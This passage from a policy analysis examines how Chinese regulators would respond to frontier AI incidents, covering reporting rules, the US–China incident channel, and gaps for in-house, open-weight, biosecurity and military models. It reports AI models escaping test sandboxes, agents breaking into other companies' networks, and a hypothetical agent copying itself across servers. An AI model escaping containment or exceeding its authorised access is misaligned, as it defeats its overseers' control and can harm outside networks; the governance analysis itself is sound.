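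The other duty concerns software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law requires the provider of a network product to fix such flaws and tell its users and the authorities. In 2021, MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security gave providers two days to report a vulnerability to MIIT's threat and vulnerability information-sharing platform. Under the National People's Congress text, a provider that doesn't fix or report a flaw can be fined RMB 50,000 to 500,000 if it also refuses to correct the failure or if the failure causes harm. The fines rise to the Cybersecurity Law's maximum if the consequences are exceptionally severe.

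Vulnerability reporting works well for ordinary software because someone can usually describe the flaw, fix it and send out an update. It works less well for dangerous abilities in AI models. If a model is good at finding security holes, the developer may have wanted it to have that ability, and each hole it finds is a vulnerability in someone else's product. MIIT could receive a dozen accurate reports about the holes without learning that one model had found them all.

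The original developer of an open-weight model might never hear about an incident. A company that runs a copy of the model is responsible for its own network, so it would report to its own provincial authority.

### Guidance for generative AI services

TC260 has written emergency guidance specifically for AI. It consulted on a draft from 18 to 31 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency*, and issued the final guide on 22 September 2025. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks. Severity depends partly on the importance of the affected service and data and on the size of the business losses.

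LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) adds that the guide describes the management measures and technical methods that providers should use in an emergency. This guidance could help a chatbot company prepare, since a plan written for an ordinary server failure may not cover how to withdraw a model or limit an agent's access to tools.

The guide is a practice document, so it doesn't bind companies the way the CAC's measures do. It also concerns generative AI services, but the escapes that worried Chinese officials in 2026 happened during testing.

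### Who takes charge of the response

China's general plan for national emergencies, revised in 2025, includes AI among the risks that officials must prepare for. The Cybersecurity Law sets out a procedure for computer network emergencies and makes the CAC the coordinator. It collects information, issues warnings, draws up emergency plans with other departments and organises drills. Each sector's regulator must write a plan for the critical infrastructure it protects.

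The law gives the authorities several powers that could be useful against a dangerous AI agent:

- When the risk of an incident rises, provincial or national departments can require others to report information, bring in experts and warn the public.
- Once an incident occurs, officials must have it investigated and require the network's operator to stop the harm from spreading.
- If the incident grows into a wider public emergency or an industrial accident, the laws on emergency response and work safety also apply.
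- In a major emergency, the State Council can approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular region.

The last power is the strongest. If an agent were copying itself across thousands of servers, cutting a region's connections might slow it down when no single company could. But it would also disrupt hospitals, payments and the responders' own communications, and it would do little about copies that had already left the region. Because the State Council must decide on or approve the cutoff, a warning would have to reach it very quickly.

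The CAC coordinates the response but doesn't control every part of it. Under the State Council regulations, the Ministry of Public Security guides and supervises the protection of critical infrastructure, with the CAC coordinating, while the telecoms regulator and other departments are responsible for their own sectors. An attack on a power grid could therefore involve the energy regulator, the police and the CAC within the first two hours.

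MIIT has a separate plan for industrial data, *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*. It covers incidents in which data is altered, destroyed, leaked or obtained illegally, if this harms national security, the public interest or the lawful rights of a person or organisation. The ministry's leading group on cybersecurity directs the response, under a national coordination mechanism for data security. If someone stole the trained parameters of an unreleased frontier model, the developer might have to follow this plan as well as the CAC's measures, provided officials treated the parameters as data within MIIT's field. The theft could be very dangerous even if the developer's network kept running normally.

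The police are the other main responders, and they have started to look at test systems. Wenzhou News' *公安网安部门公布多起不履行数据安全保护义务案* (2026), a reprinted notice from the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau, describes a Quanzhou company that tested a telephone system online without protecting the server and left it running afterwards. Attackers took it over and used it to make calls. Local police noticed the unusual calls, inspected the company and penalised it under the Cybersecurity Law.

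The bureau told companies to stop assuming that test environments carry no risk, to protect test systems to the same standard as others, and to report attacks or anomalies to the local police as soon as possible. An AI laboratory could reasonably take this as a warning about its own sandboxes. But the Quanzhou case involved an outside attacker and actual misuse, so it doesn't establish what a laboratory should do if its own model escapes and causes no damage.

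### The OpenClaw warnings

In 2026, Chinese agencies had to deal with a real case involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. A user can give the agent access to a whole computer, where it can run commands, read files and use tools across a network. People extend it with add-ons called "skills", some of which contain malicious code. Xinhua reported on 14 May that four technical bodies or ministries had responded, and a CAC official added a broader warning in September.

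| Body | What it did | When |
|---|---|---|
| CNCERT/CC | Issued high-level warnings about vulnerabilities | Before 14 May 2026 |
| MIIT | Issued high-level warnings about vulnerabilities | Before 14 May 2026 |
| China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security | Recorded 111 vulnerabilities, from access-control errors to critical code flaws | 14 to 28 April 2026 |
| National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center | Found many counterfeit skills that contained Trojans, which are malicious programs disguised as useful ones | Before 14 May 2026 |
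| CAC | Warned that attackers could turn agents with broad access into tools for breaking into networks and stealing information | 1 September 2026 |

At least part of the response was quick. The vulnerability database recorded more than seven flaws a day during those two weeks. The virus centre examined the add-ons, which a search for flaws in OpenClaw's own code could have missed. Dividing the work this way is effective when each body examines a different part of the problem. The overlap between CNCERT/CC and MIIT is harder to explain, since the Cybersecurity Law requires the CAC to coordinate the release of warnings.

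All four earlier responses treated OpenClaw mainly as software that outsiders could attack. That was a sensible priority for an agent with so much access to people's computers. They are much weaker evidence of readiness for an agent that causes harm by itself, because a list of code flaws doesn't show how a model behaves when someone tries to stop it.

Warnings also leave the decision to users, and many businesses wanted OpenClaw. The security chief of Tuya Smart, a cloud company, told Xinhua that the company had given all its staff "digital employees" based on modified versions of the agent, and had built six layers of defence around them. An expert at Alibaba Cloud advised companies against letting staff run unregulated copies at work. Xinhua did not report that any of the four bodies had ordered companies to stop using OpenClaw. Such an order would be hard to enforce against individual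 users because the software is open source.

### If Kimi K3 had escaped at its developer

In August 2026 the US company Frontier Security reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment developed by the UK AI Security Institute, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say*. The institute did not immediately comment. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a separate evaluation of the model by the institute and its American counterpart.

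The case is useful because it was a near miss. The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* reported that the model reached information outside the test environment but did not try to break into other companies' websites. American models had tried to do so in other incidents that summer.

Suppose the same thing had happened during a test at Moonshot's offices in Beijing. The table compares that case with three more harmful versions.

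| What the model does | Who would probably have to report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the sandbox and damages nothing | Moonshot, but only if it judges that a defect or other risk threatens national security or the public interest | Regulators responsible for data security | 24 hours |
| Escapes through a flaw in another company's software | That software's provider, once it knows of the flaw | MIIT's platform | 2 days |
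| Enters another Chinese company's network and causes losses of RMB 6 million | The company that suffered the loss | Its provincial cyberspace authority, and the police if it suspects a crime | 4 hours; immediately for a suspected crime |
| Shuts down a power grid for 15 minutes | The grid operator | The department that protects energy infrastructure, and the police | 1 hour |

The system works best in the power-grid case, where the harm is obvious and the operator knows whom to call, and worst in the case that resembles Kimi K3.

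Moonshot would probably not have to report the near miss under the CAC's incident measures. To count as an incident, an event must cause harm and have a negative effect on the country, society or the economy, and Latham & Watkins reads this definition as excluding some cases of unauthorised access. A model that read a few outside web pages and then stopped would be hard to fit within it. Getting past the sandbox's controls arguably harms an information system, but the definition also requires the wider negative effect. The open-ended grades refer to threats as well as actual effects, but they apply only to events that already meet the definition.

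The 24-hour rule is more likely to apply. Moonshot could treat the failed sandbox as a security defect, or the model itself as a network product with a dangerous flaw. Wang Lihong's September warning that models that bypass sandboxes are a security risk would support this. But the rule was written for data security, and a sandbox that a company uses only in-house may not count as a network product or service. The developer would also have to decide for itself that the risk threatened national security or the public interest, and a company about to launch a valuable model has a strong reason to decide that it doesn't.

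Vulnerability reporting would cover only part of the problem. If the model escaped through a flaw in commercial software, MIIT might hear about the flaw within two days. But the software company could fix it and close the case without knowing, or telling MIIT, that an AI model had found it. If Moonshot had instead misconfigured its own sandbox, there might be no product vulnerability to report.

If the model had harmed a company abroad, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, the measures might not cover the incident, because they require a negative effect on China. Hunton notes one exception, which is that if an incident abroad affects data sent from China, the Chinese organisation that sent the data must report it. Otherwise the case might fall to diplomats, who have had a China–US channel for AI incidents since September 2026.

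A near miss could still reach the authorities without a mandatory report. The measures encourage organisations and individuals to report serious incidents, and Article 15 of the Cybersecurity Law gives anyone the right to report acts that endanger cybersecurity. A department that receives such a report must pass it on if another department is responsible, and it must protect the informant's identity. A Moonshot engineer could therefore go to the CAC, MIIT or the police without first working out which was responsible.

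The weakness in handling near misses is that the authorities may not learn of them in time. Once they do, they could do more than the reporting rules suggest. They can collect information, consult experts or warn the public without proof of damage. They can also summon a company's head over a serious security risk and require changes.

Fear of punishment may make that harder. Chinese police already penalise companies for poor protection before anyone exploits it. In a case published alongside the Quanzhou one, they punished a Longyan company for leaving its visitor records unprotected, though the notice mentions no leak. A developer that voluntarily reported a sandbox escape might fear punishment for the weak sandbox. The incident measures offer leniency, but this would be less reassuring to the developer if the escape didn't count as an incident under them.

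The CAC could remove much of this uncertainty by requiring developers to report any unauthorised escape from a test environment, even if it caused no damage. Adding an example to the grading annex would probably not be enough, because Article 12 would still require harm for an event to count as an incident. The agency would need to change that definition or write a separate rule for near misses, with protection for developers that report them promptly.

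## Who speaks for China on frontier AI risk abroad?

No single Chinese body has represented the country in international talks on frontier risk. Since 2023 the lead has passed from the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) to the Foreign Ministry and then to two different vice premiers.

| Occasion | Chinese lead | Host or counterpart | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Britain, November 2023 | MOST, through a vice minister | British government | China signed the Bletchley Declaration |
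| Talks with the United States, Geneva, May 2024 | The Foreign Ministry's North America department, with five other bodies | White House National Security Council and State Department | An exchange of views |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing | French government | China signed the summit's statement |
| Dialogue with the United States, from September 2026 | Vice Premier He Lifeng | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | An agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents |

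The CAC led none of these delegations, although it decides which chatbots Chinese companies may offer to the public.

The Geneva delegation shows most clearly how many agencies have a stake in AI risk. The North America department manages relations with a group of countries, so it had to rely on the other five bodies for knowledge of AI, and it had no authority over them. As a vice premier, Zhang outranks ministers and can settle more disputes within a delegation, but he went to Paris for a single summit. CnAISDA, the association of Chinese safety institutions that launched there, speaks to foreign experts and cannot commit the government.

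### How the 2026 dialogue began

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former officials argued that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing therefore has reason to choose its delegates carefully, because the people who know most about Chinese models could also reveal the most.

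Bessent met He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September and proposed that the US and China alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that the talks had left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal.

Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue, including an emergency hotline, according to the Hong Kong outlet Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He wanted to begin work on procedures for the main dangers, such as out-of-control agents and non-state attackers.

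China confirmed the dialogue a few days later, on 24 September. Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yadong told reporters that a first session on AI had taken place during the eighth round of trade talks, as Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reported. Xi and Trump then met at the White House and agreed on the incident channel.

The two governments didn't fully agree on what to call the subject. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But Chinese ministries kept using "artificial intelligence" in the days after the summit.

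### A safety dialogue inside the trade talks

The Commerce Ministry's 28 September account, reported by Global Times, is the clearest official description of the dialogue's structure. The ministry placed the dialogue under the China–US economic and trade consultation mechanism. He Lifeng and Bessent lead the dialogue because they already lead the trade talks. The ministry also confirmed the incident channel and promised another session before the end of November.

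State media had treated AI as part of the trade talks from the start. A week earlier, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as part of economic and trade consultations.

The Foreign Ministry described the dialogue differently on the same day. The Turkish report *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, from Yeni Safak, quotes ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun calling it an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". He presented it as part of building a constructive relationship with the United States and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI.

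The two descriptions are compatible because an intergovernmental dialogue can take place within trade talks. The Commerce Ministry's account is better evidence of who is in charge, since it names the leads, the parent mechanism and the deadline. Guo's remarks show how China wants other countries to see the dialogue.

Putting AI under the trade talks avoided the need to build a new relationship, because He Lifeng and Bessent already have working teams that meet often. But if an American negotiator asked how China tests models, He Lifeng would need an answer from the CAC, which is outside his chain of command.

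The arrangement also exposes safety talks to trade disputes. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report. Bessent's department was limiting China's access to computing power while he prepared to discuss AI safety with He Lifeng. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule.

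Most of the public detail about frontier risk comes from the American side. The Commerce Ministry reported only that the first session covered the "risks and benefits" of AI. According to Yeni Safak, Bessent raised the possibility of discussing uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. In a 10 November speech, he said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He Lifeng has not publicly committed China to these topics in the same detail.

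### What happened to the November session?

It is unclear whether the session due by the end of November took place. The two governments also seem to count the sessions differently. China's Commerce Ministry says the first took place in September, while the US administration described the November talks as the first.

The original plan was to hold talks in Shenzhen, where Xi and Trump were due to meet at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet there to discuss AI risks and how to communicate during an incident. In his November speech, he still expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue.

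When the two presidents discussed AI on 19 November, Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against its safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not take major military actions autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). AsiaOne's report does not identify a Chinese body responsible for carrying this out. He Lifeng's trade mechanism would be an odd choice, since the armed forces answer to the Party's Central Military Commission.

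A conversation between presidents doesn't count as a session of the dialogue. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, an article in India's Free Press Journal that draws on the South China Morning Post, reported that He Lifeng and Bessent did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. It said the current status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear.

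The Taiwanese outlet UDN gave a later date in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, which reported that the two sides had formally confirmed a session for 27 November and that their teams had been working out the agenda, participants and topics in person and online. Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary published in Caixin on 24 November, said only that the next session was set for that month. Only the UDN report gives the exact date, and no public account of a meeting on that day is known.

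Other parts of the trade mechanism did meet in November. Its trade council held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*. A working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November. *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*, a report by Argentina's Ámbito, says the Commerce Ministry announced these talks the day after they ended and called them "frank, deep and constructive".

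The farm meeting took place a week after the new chip rule, so the dispute had not stopped all work under the mechanism. The ministry publicised that meeting even though it was fairly modest, so a similar announcement would have been natural if the AI session had gone ahead three days later. The apparent lack of an announcement is a reason to doubt that the session took place, but officials may have preferred to keep a discussion of cyberattacks and runaway agents private. Xi and Trump were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which gave both sides another occasion to report progress or set a new date.

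### Who would answer the incident channel?

Neither government appears to have announced which Chinese body will send and receive warnings. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Commerce Ministry's statement names only He Lifeng from the Chinese delegation to the dialogue, and the other members' names do not appear to be public.

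The channel may not have been working by then. Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries "are establishing" it. A vice premier cannot staff the channel full time, so China will need a permanent office for the work. Several existing bodies could provide one.

| Possible contact | Main advantage | Main weakness |
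|---|---|---|
| Commerce Ministry | Already deals with the American team through the trade talks | Does not collect reports of AI incidents |
| CAC, with CNCERT/CC | Receives domestic incident reports and regulates AI services | Has no publicly known role in the dialogue |
| Foreign Ministry | Used to delivering urgent messages between governments | Has no power over developers |
| Ministry of State Security | Has strong cyber expertise | The United States would be wary of sharing details with an intelligence service |

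The choice would matter most when a warning arrived. Suppose an American company lost control of an agent that was breaking into Chinese hospitals, and the Treasury alerted the Commerce Ministry. An official there would have to recognise the message as urgent and pass it to the CAC. The police and health authorities would also need to know. Every extra step would give the agent more time. A contact in CNCERT/CC could start warning hospitals directly, but would need other agencies to enforce any order.

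China can warn the United States about a Chinese model only if someone in the government knows what the model has done. The domestic reporting rules mostly leave out harm abroad, so the contact office might first learn of an incident from Washington. The office would also need permission to admit a fault to a rival, probably from He Lifeng or someone equally senior.

The two sides also need to agree on what deserves a warning. Bessent uses the term "serious incidents", the Commerce Ministry uses "AI-related incidents", and UDN refers to major emergencies (重大突發事件). Kimi K3's reported escape would count as an AI-related incident, but perhaps not as a serious one. If China used the narrower definition and the United States the broader one, American officials could interpret silence as concealment when Chinese officials believed they had nothing to report.

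Free Press Journal reports that Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI development strategy, proposed at a Hong Kong forum after the APEC summit that the two countries align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which incidents they must report. His proposal suggests that they had still not agreed on the most basic terms more than two months after the channel's announcement.

Distrust could make even a well-staffed channel less useful. In the November interview where Bessent described the agreement on military AI, he also said that cyberattackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official who received an alert about one of those models would have to decide whether it was a safety warning, an accusation or an argument for more chip controls. An office without its own technical staff to check the evidence would be more likely to treat the alert as a political matter.

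### The Foreign Ministry's coordinator and the proposed world body

The Foreign Ministry has a coordinator for AI affairs in its arms control department, which handles weapons treaties and United Nations disarmament talks, including those on autonomous weapons. This is probably the closest China has to a permanent diplomatic post for frontier risk, and it gives foreign diplomats a regular contact. Its placement in the arms control department suggests that the ministry sees AI partly as an international security problem.

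The coordinator's title can mislead, because the coordinator handles the Foreign Ministry's position on AI, not coordination among the agencies that regulate it. The ministry cannot order a developer to test or withdraw a model. The post also has not given the arms control department a fixed lead in talks with Washington. The North America department headed the delegation in 2024, and He Lifeng's trade team took over in 2026.

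In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang also proposed a new international institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which would likely be based in Shanghai. The proposal is part of the same diplomatic effort as Guo's call for a central role for the United Nations, and it covers spreading access to AI as well as managing its risks. The organisation could give China a permanent seat in global discussions, but it would still be unclear who in Beijing must act when a Chinese model becomes dangerous, unless China also named an agency to carry out what the organisation agreed.

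### Why does the lead keep changing?

One explanation is that China has not decided at home who is responsible for frontier risk. It has had four different leads in three years of talks, and they have not all come from the same part of the system. Indecision at home would fit the competition among agencies to own the body that became CnAISDA. It would also explain why the Foreign Ministry took five other bodies to Geneva, since none of them could have covered the whole subject alone.

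But China's choice of delegates doesn't closely match which agencies lead AI policy at home. By November 2023 the lead had passed from MOST to the CAC and the NDRC, yet China sent a MOST vice minister to Britain.

The host, the topic and the counterpart help explain whom China sends. Britain's technology ministry organised the 2023 summit, so China's science ministry was a natural match. In Geneva the American side came from the White House and the State Department, and China sent diplomats who specialise in the United States. The Paris summit brought together national leaders, which called for someone of higher rank than a ministry official. In 2026 Trump gave the work to his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who according to Mint is the lead American official on relations with China. He Lifeng was already Bessent's counterpart.

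The American lead also changed, from national security officials and diplomats in 2024 to the Treasury in 2026. This alone does not show that the Treasury had become the regulator of American AI models, and He Lifeng's role is similarly limited evidence of who regulates AI in China. If a later US president moved the dialogue back to the State Department, China would probably give the Foreign Ministry the lead again, regardless of any changes to its domestic rules.

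It is easy to find a reason for each choice afterwards, and four occasions are too few to test this explanation. The explanation also covers only who led each delegation. A country with a settled lead authority could still send a diplomat or a vice premier to speak, but officials from that authority would normally come too, and foreigners would get to know them. There is no public list of who accompanied He Lifeng in September, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials from the CAC, the NDRC or another body are starting to attend regularly.

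The changing leads are weak evidence that responsibility is unsettled at home, because protocol could have produced the same sequence. China's choice of office for the incident channel will be better evidence. It can send a new delegation to every summit, but the channel needs an office that will remain in place after the negotiations end. If China chooses the CAC or CNCERT/CC, the office receiving foreign warnings will also have a role in the domestic response. If it leaves the channel with the trade team, officials will need to set up a way to pass warnings from the trade negotiators to the regulators before the first serious alert arrives.

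## Which frontier risks does no agency clearly cover?

Chinese AI rules mostly apply to public services, computer networks or research projects. Four kinds of frontier case fit these categories badly. The table gives the closest rule for each and where its coverage ends.

| Situation | Closest rule | Who would act | What they could order | Where the rule stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company trains a model and uses it only in-house | AI ethics measures, 2026 | The company's own ethics committee | Suspend or end the project | Requires no test for dangerous abilities |
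| Others download and modify an open-weight model | Generative AI measures, 2023 | CAC and its co-signers | Suspend a public service in China | Excludes private use |
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Biosecurity Law | Health, science and agriculture authorities; police for crimes | Stop prohibited research and seize equipment | Sets no duties for general-purpose AI |
| The military uses a model | The military's own rules | Central Military Commission | Anything within the armed forces | Little is public about how it assesses AI risk |

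### Models that stay inside a company

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) exclude most in-house work. Article 2, in AGORA's English translation, exempts companies and research institutions that "research, develop, and use generative AI technology" without offering a service to the public in mainland China.

The CAC added this exclusion after a public consultation. Its April 2023 draft covered both the development and the use of AI products that served the public, according to *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), a comparison of the draft and final texts by the law firm Han Kun. In *平衡与发展* (2023), Han Kun explains that the change greatly reduced the burden on companies developing models and reassured those that wanted to use AI for their own work.

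The exclusion reaches well beyond early research. A company has no duties under the measures if it only:

- trains a model and tests it before launch;
- runs the finished model in-house, for example to write code or help build the next model;
- sells access to customers abroad.

The boundary is also unclear because the measures do not define "the public". They treat a company as a provider even if customers can use its model only by connecting their own software to it through a programming interface. But a developer that gave twenty business partners this access could argue that they are not the public.

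Most leading developers already run a public chatbot, and the CAC's power over it gives the agency some basis, though a limited one, for examining the company's next model. Article 7 regulates how providers train their models, but it deals with data quality, copyright and personal information. Inspectors can ask about training data and algorithms, but the inspections concern services. Suspending the chatbot would not stop the in-house model from running.

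The CAC could still summon the company's head under the Cybersecurity Law if it learned of a serious security risk. In early November 2026, an NDRC official said China intends to build security measures into the development process, Ding and Anderson report in Bloomberg's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. That could eventually narrow the gap, but someone would have to inspect models during training, and the official's reported remarks did not assign that job to any agency.

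### Open-weight models that others modify

Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Researchers reported the following month that it had escaped a sandbox, but by then an order to Moonshot could not have withdrawn every copy.

A developer can switch off a closed model after release. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*.

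How the generative AI measures apply to an open-weight model depends on what each person does with it:

- **The developer** must file any public chatbot that it runs on the model in China. It is less clear that publishing the parameters counts as providing a "service".
- **A Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on the model** becomes a provider, with the same duties as any other.
- **A private user in China** has no duties under the measures, even after removing the model's safeguards.
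- **A foreign user** comes under the measures only by offering a service to the Chinese public. The CAC can then have other bodies take technical measures against the service.

Removing a model's safeguards in private therefore doesn't violate the measures. Using the altered model to break into a network would violate the Cybersecurity Law, but by then the attack would have begun. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers have already used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

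Beijing could do more before a model is released. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* argues that the government already has the regulatory power to limit open releases, and that its failure to do so suggests officials are not worried enough to block them. The claim about regulatory power is convincing, because only a few companies make the leading models and they all need the government's goodwill.

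The second part is less certain. Officials might see the danger and still think open models are worth the risk. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi's July 2026 speech encouraged open source and then called for AI to be secure and controllable. He concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance the two. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in early July that some analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent.

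The export controls proposed in October would be the most direct limit so far. Kimi K3 is well above the draft's threshold of two trillion parameters, so a new model of that size would need a licence if officials treated publishing the weights online as an export. The draft would do little about copies that people share and modify within China.

### Help with a biological or chemical weapon

TC260's framework warns about AI and weapons but is not binding. The closest binding text is the Biosecurity Law, which took effect in April 2021. NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2020) records an amendment in April 2024. The law's original version, as published in Chinese in the legislature's gazette, does not mention AI.

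Article 61 of that version bans biological weapons and forbids anyone to help others acquire them "in any way", according to the English text in China Daily's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020). A person who deliberately used a chatbot to design a pathogen for a terrorist group would clearly violate the ban. Whether the chatbot's developer would also violate it is less clear, because the article does not specify whether a helper must know what the help is for. None of the law's fines is tied specifically to this ban, so a case against the developer would probably depend on criminal law.

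The more detailed rules on biotechnology research cover work that applies science and engineering to understand, modify, synthesise or use living things. Building a specialised model that designs viruses could plausibly fit this definition, but training a general-purpose chatbot probably doesn't.

If officials decided that a project did fit, they would have strong powers. High-risk and medium-risk projects need approval or registration, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. If the work is of a kind that the state prohibits, the health, science or agriculture authorities can:

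- order it to stop;
- confiscate technical materials and equipment;
- fine the organisation RMB 1 million to 10 million, or 10 to 20 times its illegal gains if these reach RMB 1 million;
- ban the people responsible from related work for ten years or even for life.

#### Who coordinates biosecurity?

Biosecurity has a formal coordination system, which frontier AI lacks. The Party's central body for national security makes the main decisions, and a National Biosecurity Work Coordination Mechanism brings the relevant departments together. According to the China Daily text, its members are the departments for health, agriculture, science and foreign affairs, along with "relevant military organs".

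The CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of State Security are not on that list. But the Chinese text puts *deng* (等, "and others") after the four civilian departments, so the CAC could probably join without a change in the law. For now, the most natural link is MOST, because it belongs to the mechanism and also helps run AI ethics reviews.

Neither the Biosecurity Law's 2020 text nor the main AI rules give a health, science or security body the specific task of checking whether AI models could help someone make a weapon. A health official could argue that the task is implied, because Article 15 of the law requires departments to investigate promptly and take the necessary measures when monitoring or an outside report reveals a possible biosecurity risk. Inspectors can enter premises, copy records, and seal sites or seize tools connected with a suspected violation.

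These powers could apply to an AI company. Concordia AI's finding that a DeepSeek model beat human scores on some biology tests might justify questions from the health ministry. The ministry would then need people who understand both pathogens and AI models. Asia Society finds that China's technical institutes do not appear to have built ties with biosecurity experts, as their American counterpart has. It adds that the US nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

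#### Controls on materials

The best argument that existing law is adequate is that making a biological weapon takes equipment and biological agents as well as knowledge. The Biosecurity Law requires buyers to register listed equipment and agents, and forbids individuals to buy or possess them. These controls apply whether an attacker learned the method from a chatbot or a textbook.

Their value depends on keeping the lists up to date, because a capable model might suggest a method that avoids every listed item. Article 62 requires departments to list any "technology" that people could use for bioterrorism or biological weapons, so they could arguably add some kinds of AI model without new legislation.

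The law is much less useful against chemical weapons because it covers toxins from living organisms, such as ricin, but not nerve agents made from industrial chemicals. A chemical case would depend on chemical controls and criminal law. Sheehan and Singer explain that TC260 asks each sector's regulator to adapt the risk-grading system in TC260's framework. This could encourage the regulators responsible for chemicals to consider AI.

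### The military's separate chain

The generative AI measures cover services offered to the public, so they do not cover a model that the military uses internally. Chinese law can also leave military matters to the Central Military Commission. For example, under Article 87 of the Biosecurity Law's 2020 text, the commission makes its own rules for the military's biosecurity work, based on the law's principles. A military laboratory that used AI to study pathogens would follow those rules.

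Public sources contain more information about how the military finds AI than about how it assesses the risks. Asia Society describes a separate channel run by the commission's science and technology body. Its "rapid response groups", set up in 2018, look for commercial breakthroughs and connect them with military users. The groups have been visibly active in Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen. Asia Society says this channel gives the military a direct way to track frontier AI and send assessments to its leaders.

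Those assessments could cover dangers, but the groups' known purpose is to find useful technology. A unit that wants a model for its hacking ability may not be the best judge of the model's safety. The commission's science body also helped issue the 2023 ethics rules, but this does not show that it reviews military AI under them.

China has made some political commitments on military AI. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed in Lima that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. As of June 2026, Asia Society considered this the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI. Bessent later reported a broader understanding between Xi and Trump on major military actions. Agreements between leaders do not show who in the Chinese military would test a system before use or investigate a failure.

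The military may well have testers and strict rules that it keeps secret, as other armed forces do. It doesn't need a published rule to act, since a commander can order a unit to stop using a system. The gap is clearer where military and civilian responsibilities meet. If a military AI agent escaped into hospital networks, the CAC and the health authorities would need to know what it was designed to do, and the military commission might treat that as secret. Xi leads both the military commission and the national security commission, so he could order the military commission to share the information, but the case would have to reach him first.

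### Have agencies acted without a specific rule?

Officials can fill some of these gaps without new legislation by calling in a company's managers, issuing guidance or passing on instructions through the Party. A company that needs approval for its next chatbot has good reason to cooperate.

In the clearest reported case, the Commerce Ministry led meetings in the summer of 2026 with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, and NDRC officials attended, according to The Straits Times. The meetings covered open and closed models, including some not yet released. Reuters relied on three unnamed people, and the companies and agencies did not respond to its questions.

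If the report is right, ministries can discuss an unreleased model with its developer even though Article 2 exempts such models from the generative AI measures. But the officials seem to have been mainly concerned with keeping valuable technology in China. They also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology and limits on who could invest in start-ups. The report is therefore weaker evidence that they would step in over a dangerous model with little commercial or military value.

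Transpacifica suggested two signs that the government was restricting open models. One was that companies known for open releases would start keeping their best models closed. The other was that open models would come with limits required by the government. By November there was some evidence of both:

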